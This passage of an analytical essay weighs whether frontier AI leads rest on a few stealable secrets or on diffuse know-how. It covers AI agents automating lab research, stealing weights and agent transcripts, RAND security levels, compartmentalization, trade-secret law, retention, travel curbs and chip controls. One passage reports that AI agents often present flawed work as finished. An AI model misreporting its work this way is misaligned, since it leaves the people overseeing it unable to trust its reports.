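| East German electronics | In part | Often | Yes | No | Gains, but the gap still widened |
| Libyan bomb | No | Yes | Through one supplier | Yes | No bomb |
| Chinese stealth fighter | In part | Yes | Apparently | Fairly | A weaker aircraft, with unknown time saved |

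There are too few cases to say how much each advantage matters. The best evidence on the speed of technological change comes from the companies that thieves targeted. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) covers 164 publicly known cases of attempted espionage against American companies and attributes 79% of them to China. After a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years compared with other firms in its industry. Failed attempts had no such effect.

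The revenue losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli's explanation is that where companies spend heavily on research, a stolen technology would soon have been obsolete anyway. Frontier AI is an extreme example of a research-heavy industry, so this pattern suggests that a single theft should do an AI company less lasting harm than it would do a paint maker. But the sample contains only discovered and reported thefts, and a 40% fall in revenue is surprisingly large for the loss of one set of secrets.

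The victims' losses also didn't produce clear gains for China. American exports in the targeted industries fell by about 60% over ten years, while Chinese exports fell at first and then recovered, with no net increase. The comparison is less reliable for China, because its exports rose in industries where the attempted theft had failed. Exports also don't measure every benefit a government might want, and 88% of the targeted industries make goods with both civilian and military uses, compared with 47% of all industries.

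A spy who stays in place can partly offset rapid change by sending each new method as it appears. The thief's lag in methods is then roughly the time it takes to steal a method plus the time to get it working. An AI developer that needed two months to steal each method and three to get it working would stay about five months behind the leader, however quickly the leader made discoveries.

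## Whether automated research turns know-how into something that can be stolen

Klaus Fuchs could give the Soviet Union a description of the American bomb, but not the people to build it. Aschenbrenner thinks AI will remove that limit. In Situational Awareness, he worries most that China will steal the weights of a model that can do AI research, just as such models are about to speed up progress enormously. China could then automate its own research immediately, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead "would vanish".

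This argument is stronger than the one about a few breakthroughs because it is consistent with most of the know-how view. A lead may well rest on hundreds of people who know which experiments to run and why a training run has failed. But if AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little help, take over that work, the skill will be stored in model weights, code, written instructions and logs of past experiments. A thief can copy these files without understanding the skill.

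Stealing a laboratory's AI research agents would give a thief its know-how only if the agents are good at the parts of research that put one laboratory ahead of another. The agents must also stay good at this work without the laboratory's tools, data and staff, and the thief must have enough compute to run many copies.

### How much of the research agents do

Anthropic's own index estimates that its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) explains that "leads" means that agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. Agents didn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures how much of the work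 the models lead, not how much skill that work requires, so the 26% could consist largely of tasks that any competent laboratory can do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may come from researchers handing over different tasks. Results also vary greatly by type of work, according to the report and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

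| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

A thief would need the last of these early on. Stolen agents can't do any research until someone gets them running on the thief's chips, which may differ from the original ones. Agents at OpenAI succeeded at this kind of work only a quarter of the time, on systems that OpenAI's staff understood.

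Agents also contribute little to deciding what to try. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers rarely used them for high-level planning in August. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), when pretraining researchers named core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited all of them to people. This began to change with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. One researcher credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

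Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers said agents still lacked research taste, but that one had no confidence people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Anthropic's faster pace

In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November, after 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main result, that the rate at which benchmark scores rise has increased 1.9-fold since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no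 ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in May about a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

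The doubling is the best evidence so far that AI has become an important part of a laboratory's research ability. But METR was told that most of the gain came from agents assisting people. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR didn't think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A thief who took these agents would therefore multiply the skill of his own staff but would still lack Anthropic's staff.

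McCandlish also gave some support to the older argument about short secrets. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes McCandlish as saying that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". Rivals already know that Anthropic uses Claude heavily, so he presumably meant something more specific that a competitor could use after reading about it. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it also had commercial reasons to withhold the details.

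### What the agents would lose outside the laboratory

To work through a large project, a model needs supporting software, which Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* calls an agent harness. Getting a harness should be a minor problem for a thief, since anyone can already read the code of Codex CLI and Claude Code.

Losing access to the laboratory's code, notes and earlier results would matter more. An agent inside the laboratory can look these up. Without them, a stolen model would be more like a brilliant new employee than an experienced one. The difference would be smaller if the laboratory had already trained the model on much of this material, but outsiders don't know how much it used.

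Automation also creates many more records to steal. Engineers often don't write down how they fixed a fault, but an agent that fixes one leaves a transcript. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that OpenAI's researchers are asking for less help on an internal troubleshooting channel because agents now do much of the debugging. One team has stopped holding support sessions with human staff. The transcripts probably now contain some of what those staff knew.

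Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that the company's most-used internal platform produces 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week. If each took up 100 kilobytes, a week's transcripts would fill 5 to 10 terabytes, several times Dean's estimate for a model's weights. Many must be routine or useless, and no team of people could read them all. But a thief who also had the model could use it to search them, so a large collection of stolen documents would be more useful to that thief than one was to Linwei Ding.

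A thief who wants the laboratory's skill, and not just a capable model, has to take the weights, the code and a good part of the logs. Automated research may therefore make know-how possible to steal without making a lead any easier to give away in conversation.

Some skill would still stay with the staff. Agents often present work as finished when it contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI's researchers have learned where to look for these mistakes, and a thief's staff would have to learn this too. Even so, Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal poll preferred working with the newest internal model, a file that could be stolen, to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

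Stolen agents also go out of date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three internal models whose training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. A thief who took the first as soon as it was ready would have been two models behind by the end of October. Aschenbrenner would reply that a stolen agent, unlike an ordinary stolen product, can help build its own successor. How quickly it could do that depends on the thief's chips and staff.

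### Chips and human direction

Agents use a lot of compute. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, and that those at the 90th percentile used about $23,000. Giving 500 researchers the median amount would cost about $440 million a year, three times what MiniMax spent in a year on all its research and development compute. Running stolen weights on one's own chips should cost less than list price, but the agents' experiments need chips as well.

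In an interview cited by Pistillo and colleagues, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested that even "all the most brilliant people in the world" would probably make less progress with a hundredth of the compute than a frontier company makes now. This is only a guess, but a country with few chips would be in the same position if it stole an automated researcher. Aschenbrenner's scenario depends heavily on his expectation that China will have plenty of chips and power.

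In the survey of 101 OpenAI employees, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If 70% of the compute with agents is as good as 100% without them, having today's agents is roughly like having 1.4 times the compute. At Aschenbrenner's basic rate of progress, a gain of that size takes slightly less than four months. A rival that already has decent agents would gain less from stealing better ones.

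Human attention is scarce too. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for someone to respond, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues quote. But in one recent project, agents designed every experiment, and people did little except set the direction.

An example shows how much depends on the work left to people. Suppose a research project would take a leader's staff 100 days and a rival's less skilled staff 200. Agents work ten times as fast as the leader's staff, but they can do only part of the project. The table shows how many days the whole project takes. In the last column, the rival has a tenth of the compute, so its agents take ten times as long.

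| Share agents can do | Leader | Rival without agents | Rival with stolen agents | Rival with stolen agents and a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Half | 55 | 200 | 105 | 150 |
| 90% | 19 | 200 | 29 | 110 |
| All | 10 | 200 | 10 | 100 |

When agents can do half the project, stealing them nearly halves the time a rival needs, but the leader is still almost twice as fast. When agents can do all of it, the difference in staff disappears, as Aschenbrenner predicts. The theft then saves 190 days instead of 95. Compute is the only difference left, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is still ten times slower.

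Today's laboratories seem closer to the second row than the last, but that could change soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which research there is close to fully automated by the end of 2027. The extrapolation assumes that agents will improve at choosing research directions as quickly as they improved at engineering.

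### Rivals with agents of their own

The table overstates the value of theft in one respect, because every serious rival has agents. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the frontier by most of the measures above, and anyone can use them for research. If they help followers work out the leaders' methods sooner, stealing those methods will save less time. DeepSeek needed about four months to produce its own version of o1's reasoning. If good agents had cut that to two months, stealing the complete method could have saved at most two months.

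Agents may be especially helpful to someone who has heard only the general idea. The OpenAI researcher whose idea began to work after Codex changed it was missing a detail, much like a rival who has learned only part of a secret. A careless remark could become more dangerous, because the listener's agents might work out the rest. But a product announcement could give everyone the same start without any spying.

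Rediscovery still takes experiments, and agents don't make the chips needed to run them any cheaper, so a well-funded company would benefit more than a small one. Leaders also have better agents than followers. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that once models help build their successors, an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself". Anthropic has an interest in this view, which supports its case for export controls and its appeal to investors.

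If Anthropic is right, followers should start to fall further behind. Epoch AI estimates that the gap between open and closed models is only about a month longer than it was in October 2025. But that comparison covers only released models, and METR's estimate of a doubling relies partly on models that Anthropic hadn't released. The gap between laboratories' unreleased models could therefore have widened without affecting Epoch's estimates.

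## What each view implies for security policy

An AI lab has to decide how to protect its lead before anyone has settled what that lead consists of. If the lead rests on a few secrets, as few people as possible should know them. If it rests on shared skill, the lab should keep its staff together, let them talk freely, and focus more on protecting its files and chips. Some measures help in both cases, but a few of the strictest would protect a lead based on secrets and damage one based on shared skill.

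| Measure | If a few secrets carry the lead | If know-how carries the lead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting information among staff | Strong case | Weak, and may do harm | Slower research |
| Vetting and monitoring staff | Strong for those who know the details | Modest | Slower hiring, and some people refuse |
| Isolated facilities | Strong | Weak | Less contact between teams |
| Limits on publication | Strong | Weak | Less outside help and scrutiny |
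| Security for model weights | Strong | Strong | Money and some inconvenience |
| Chip export controls | Fair | Strong | Lost sales, and a push for Chinese chips |
| Retention pay | Fair | Strong | Money |
| Non-compete terms | Fair | Strong for a company, weak for a country | Fewer new companies |
| Easier immigration | Doubtful | Strong | More people to vet |
| Limits on staff travel | Fair | Strong against emigration | Harder recruitment |

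These ratings are judgments, and most depend on the attacker. For example, a rule that prevents careless conversations may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service.

### Five levels of protection

RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights is the most detailed public plan for guarding such secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection and match each to a class of attacker.

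| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget | What changes for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Very little beyond ordinary computer security |
| 2 | One professional working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals working for months, or a disloyal employee | Up to $1 million | Formal compartments, with access lists and monitoring |
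| 4 | 100 specialists working for a year with a state's help | Up to $10 million | Two-person approval, travel rules, and remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists working for years with a state's help | Up to $1 billion | No remote work, no membership of two top compartments, and perhaps housing on site |

Levels 1 and 2 mostly require good ordinary security practice, which many AI companies may already follow. Level 3 is close to what careful defense contractors do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that levels 4 and 5 would reshape how a company operates. Some of the buildings and clearances would take years to arrange, and a company would probably need the government's help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say which level a company should choose, because that depends on what its secrets are worth and who wants them.

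The levels are based on expert judgment. RAND consulted 20 people in connection with a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, ten in person and ten in writing. They rated how feasible each kind of theft was for each class of attacker and how well the defenses would work. The researchers then looked for cases where the attackers outmatched the defenses, adjusted the levels, and interviewed eight experts about their reasoning.

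Only one participant listed AI research as an area of expertise, while four listed security engineering and four security leadership. The group was therefore well placed to judge defenses but less able to judge how much they would slow a research team, and the report does not estimate the slowdown at any level. The experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, though both sides generally accepted that strict security was needed and would slow work down.

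They did agree that compartmentalization, or dividing information so that each group knows only its own part, should be central. A company can't lock an insight in one place, because it exists in code, notes, messages and people's heads. The company can only reduce the number of places that hold the insight and the number of people who know it, and make sure that nobody has everything.

The report illustrates this with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. Dr. Chen, who works on data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of text. With no compartments, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the training team's leader gives her a summary. At level 3, an authorized researcher writes a version that leaves out the techniques, and the company logs the transfer. At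 level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through an administrator, and two people hand-carry the answer to her on a storage device. A thief who stole everything her team had would learn how the recipe responds to data, but not the recipe itself.

### Why weights are easier to protect

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, dealt with protecting weights, which is simpler than protecting insights because weights are a file. A company can keep the file on a few servers and control who reaches it. At level 2 and above on the report's scale, no copy may be kept on a laptop. A summary of the report by Irregular, whose chief executive was a coauthor, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that all 38 also threaten insights, and added six more, mainly because people can talk about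 insights.

Weights are hard to protect against the strongest attackers. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the 2024 report, current methods probably can't secure future models that have to interact with the internet. But securing weights interferes with research much less than securing insights does, since people can use a model without holding a copy of it and can discuss it freely with colleagues. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

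Both views support guarding model weights. The weights contain some of their developers' know-how, so a company that attributes its lead mostly to know-how has as much reason to guard them as one that attributes it to secrets.

### What silos do to shared skill

If the imaginary company leads because of its recipe, giving Dr. Chen a summary works well because she gets what she needs and only a few people know the secret. But whoever writes the summary has to know which details matter to her. When nobody fully understands why a method works, as Szulanski found in many transfers inside companies, the writer may leave out the detail that would have solved her problem, and she won't know to ask for it.

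Silos also add little protection for know-how, because no single employee can take what a team knows how to do together. They hinder work most in a company where people make progress by combining what they know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that, for this reason, keeping people out of more than one compartment is "particularly challenging" in AI research.

Teams that can't see one another's results can also waste money repeating failed experiments. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute outside its final training runs. If 5% of that had gone to such repeats, the company would have wasted about $225 million.

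The Manhattan Project had the same conflict. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted scientists to know only what their own jobs required. At Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow a weekly colloquium where scientists could discuss the whole bomb. This openness probably helped them develop implosion, but it also helped Klaus Fuchs understand the design he passed on. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list the Manhattan Project's secrecy among the precedents to study. They also ask how much secure rooms slow down government projects. Good answers would help settle how much silos hinder the work.

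AI agents make the choice harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an internal assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one compartment's work to someone in another. The company can limit each agent to what its user may see, but then the agent loses access to old logs and results that make it useful.

A company can also temporarily restrict information about one project to selected staff. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had done this with o1, requiring staff to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. The project stayed secret for about ten months and OpenAI finished the model, so such restrictions needn't prevent a company from completing the work. But one case can't show that the restrictions kept the project secret.

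### When a 10% slowdown pays

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposes that laboratories first adopt the security practices of secretive hedge funds, then move quickly toward something like a military program. Researchers would need security clearances and work in secure rooms, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. Data centers would have no connection to outside networks, and the National Security Agency or a similar body would keep testing the defenses. He thinks this level of security requires the government. An expert told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI if that were its top priority.

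He accepts that security might slow research by 10%. No company wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it. But he argues that the country would clearly do better to keep a lead built at 90% speed than to lose its whole lead to leaks.

His comparison assumes that theft is certain without the measures and impossible with them, and that the thief gains the whole lead. A simple calculation can relax these assumptions. Let s be the slowdown, p the amount by which the measures reduce the chance of a successful theft in a year, and m the number of months that a theft would give a rival. The measures are worth their cost if

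p × m > 12 × s

With a 10% slowdown, the laboratory loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would give the rival six months of progress, the measures must cut the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points, for example from 50% to below 30%. The table shows the reduction needed to break even.

| Slowdown | Theft worth 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
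| 2% | 8 points | 4 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 40 points | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 20% | 80 points | 40 points | 20 points | 10 points |

Aschenbrenner's case is strong if leads last a year or more, as he expected. It is weaker for shorter leads, because a theft can't gain a rival more time than it is behind. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average. If a theft closed that whole gap, security measures would have to cut the chance of theft by 17 percentage points to justify a 10% slowdown. If the rival needed three months to get the stolen method working, the required cut would be 30 points, which would be hard for a private company to achieve against a determined state.

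On the know-how view, silos would slow research by more than 10%, and a stolen technique would give the rival fewer months. With a 20% slowdown and a theft worth three months, the measures would have to cut the chance of theft by 80 percentage points, and hardly any could. Measures that barely slow research are worthwhile on either view. If a company could get most of the benefit of level 2 for a 2% slowdown, it would need a reduction of only 8 percentage points, even for a theft worth three months.

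Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries gain little by giving up safety rules for speed, because technological leads soon disappear. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. On that reasoning, losing a month or so to security matters little. But security measures would slow developers every year, while a thief can close the same gap only once. Developers working at 90% speed for three years would lose 3.6 months, about half of a seven-month lead. The lead would shrink by less if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would then slow down too.

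Aschenbrenner is more convincing when he calls security a collective problem. Suppose three American companies know the same technique, and each has a 40% chance of losing it to a foreign rival within a year. If these risks are independent, the rival has a 78% chance of getting the technique from at least one of them. If one company cuts its own risk to 10%, the rival's chance falls only to 68%. If all three do so, it falls to 27%. If the added security slows work by 10%, one company's effort is worthwhile only if the theft would save the rival at least 11 months or so, while the joint effort is worthwhile if it would save slightly more than two. Leading laboratories seem to find many of the same simple ideas, so a common standard would probably achieve much more than the same spending by one careful company.

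The calculation weights every month equally. Aschenbrenner thinks the months just before AI takes over AI research will matter far more than earlier ones, because a longer lead would leave time to make the new systems safe. He therefore wants companies to adopt strict security early, when mistakes and delays do less harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise advise companies that might need the top security levels to start now on the parts that take longest.

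### What trade-secret law covers

American law protects a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue over theft, bribery or a broken promise of confidentiality. Rivals may still discover the same thing themselves, or work it out by taking apart a product they obtained legally. Courts usually let employees use their general knowledge, skill and experience in a new job.

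The owner of a trade secret has to identify the information it wants to protect. Suppose an engineer leaves a laboratory knowing a two-sentence rule for ordering training data. The rule can be a trade secret, and her old employer can sue if she passes it on. She is free to use her general ability to notice when a training run is about to go wrong, even if she learned it entirely at her old employer's expense. Her memory of which experiments failed can also count as a trade secret, but her old employer would find it hard to prove that she avoided a dead end because she remembered it.

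The law protects a lead built on secrets far better than one built on know-how. Silos also help in court, because they are evidence that the company took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. But a lawsuit comes after the loss and requires proof of what the competitor received, which xAI couldn't supply against OpenAI. Lawsuits are also of little use against a foreign government. Barnett and Scher treat the strength of these legal barriers as an open question.

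### Keeping people and attracting them

If a lead rests on diffuse know-how, a company can help protect it by paying employees to stay. Suppose OpenAI gave 500 key people an extra $5 million each, and took the $2.5 billion from the roughly $50 billion it has committed to compute for 2026. It would have 5% less compute, a loss that about two weeks of algorithmic progress would offset at Aschenbrenner's basic rate. That seems worthwhile if it keeps a research organization together. High pay does less to protect secrets, since employees can stay for years and still reveal them.

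Non-compete terms, which temporarily bar people from joining a rival, keep both secrets and skill from competitors. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, has long refused to enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationwide in 2024, but a court blocked the rule and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025. Britain enforces reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used terms of up to a year for some staff there.

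Companies and countries have different interests in non-competes. When a researcher moves from Google to OpenAI, Google loses their expertise but the United States doesn't, and the best methods may spread faster among American laboratories. Strict non-competes might also have prevented former OpenAI staff from founding Anthropic. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, non-competes do little good unless they stop people from going abroad, and a company in Beijing could easily ignore them.

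Immigration policy involves a similar conflict. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI researchers, found that in 2022 about as many top researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China as in the United States. On the know-how view, welcoming researchers educated in China is one of the best ways to build a lead, and it also deprives China of their skill. Someone who thinks a lead rests on short secrets will worry more that relatives or officials in China could pressure these researchers.

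RAND's level 5 would intensify this conflict by limiting the most sensitive insights to cleared people from a single country, such as American citizens and permanent residents, and preventing routine sharing with foreign staff. A laboratory that applied these limits broadly could lose many of its best researchers. The decision to restrict access is easier if, as Aschenbrenner believes, only a few dozen people need the details of a breakthrough, because everyone else could keep working on other things.

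Careful vetting is less drastic than excluding people by nationality. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts, recommends personnel checks designed for access to sensitive AI work. Such checks could look for debts, threats or undisclosed foreign employers. But vetting isn't among the ten priorities that participants rated most important. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, followed by sharing information about threats and incidents.

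### China's limits on travel

China has restricted its AI researchers' movements more than the United States has. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, DeepSeek's staff began handing in their passports in March 2025, soon after the company released R1. Around the same time, officials reportedly warned leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal technical information.

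In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. The Straits Times carried the story as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, attributing it to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said officials were choosing people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. It was unclear how many people the restrictions covered. By late September some executives' spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips, according to another Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

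New regulations have accompanied these instructions. Foreign investment rules that took effect in July 2026 restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, writes that new exit and entry rules let officials stop engineers and founders from leaving. In a milder official account, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026), a professor at China's police university describes what appear to be the same rules as protection for travelers. Confirming Prior's claim would require the text of the regulation.

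Travel limits on AI engineers make more sense if leads rest on know-how than if they rest on a few short secrets. An engineer who can't leave China can still tell a secret to a visitor or send it in a message. But if her value lies in her skill, a foreign company gets little benefit from it unless she moves. Beijing's order that Meta undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company that had relocated from China to Singapore, suggests that officials worry about losing teams as well as techniques.

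The policy also has drawbacks for China. Li, an analyst at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, says in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that with less movement across borders, "what stops moving is the tacit layer". A country that is behind normally gains when its engineers learn abroad and return. The Straits Times adds that Chinese companies may find it harder to recruit, and that ambitious engineers may emigrate earlier, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict. If many do, the restrictions will help the countries they were meant to work against.

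American laboratories would adopt some travel limits under RAND's levels 4 and 5, but for a much smaller group. The Australian institute argues that open societies should not copy China's controls and should instead retain researchers with better funding and carefully designed safeguards. That approach also makes sense if AI leads rest on know-how, because the United States gains more from foreign researchers who want to come than it would from stopping its own from leaving.

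### Publication and chips

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, long the most open of the leading laboratories, could hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. That delay makes sense if rivals need about six months to catch up anyway. An indefinite ban would do more harm, because researchers like to publish and outsiders often improve on what they read. It would also do less good than it once would have, because Chinese developers publish strong methods of their own.

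Governments could go further by using secrecy laws. Barnett and Scher mention the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets American officials keep a patent application secret, and the doctrine that some nuclear information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. These laws suit short, identifiable ideas. They would be very hard to apply to AI methods that several companies and countries may discover within months of each other. They would also make it harder for outsiders to check what a laboratory is doing.

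Chip export controls don't depend on keeping anything secret. A rival with few chips gets less from whatever it steals, so controls are useful even if security fails. Their costs include lost sales for American companies. Barnett and Scher add that scarcity may push Chinese engineers to invent more efficient methods and build their own chips.

In December 2025 President Trump moved to loosen American chip controls, saying he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was well behind Nvidia's newest chips but much better than any the rules had previously allowed. On Aschenbrenner's view this matters less than guarding secrets, but if AI leads rest on diffuse know-how, it gives up one of the few advantages a government can directly control.

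### Measures worth taking on either view

Good security for model weights and other large files, such as code repositories, records of failed experiments and transcripts of AI agents' work, would help whichever view is right. On either view, Levels 1 and 2 of RAND's security scale are cheap enough to be worth meeting, and retention pay and chip controls are also reasonable.

Companies may still spend too little on these things, because the country gets part of the benefit. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend public money for measures that a company can't justify commercially. They also disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories and could profit from several of their proposals. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the details, but it doesn't affect the argument for public money.

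The best compromise on silos is probably to use them sparingly and remove them early. A company could restrict access to a technique that is short, valuable and unlikely to occur to rivals soon, and let the rest of its staff talk freely. Once the company releases a product that reveals the technique, or a competitor publishes it, the restriction protects very little but still slows the company's own researchers.
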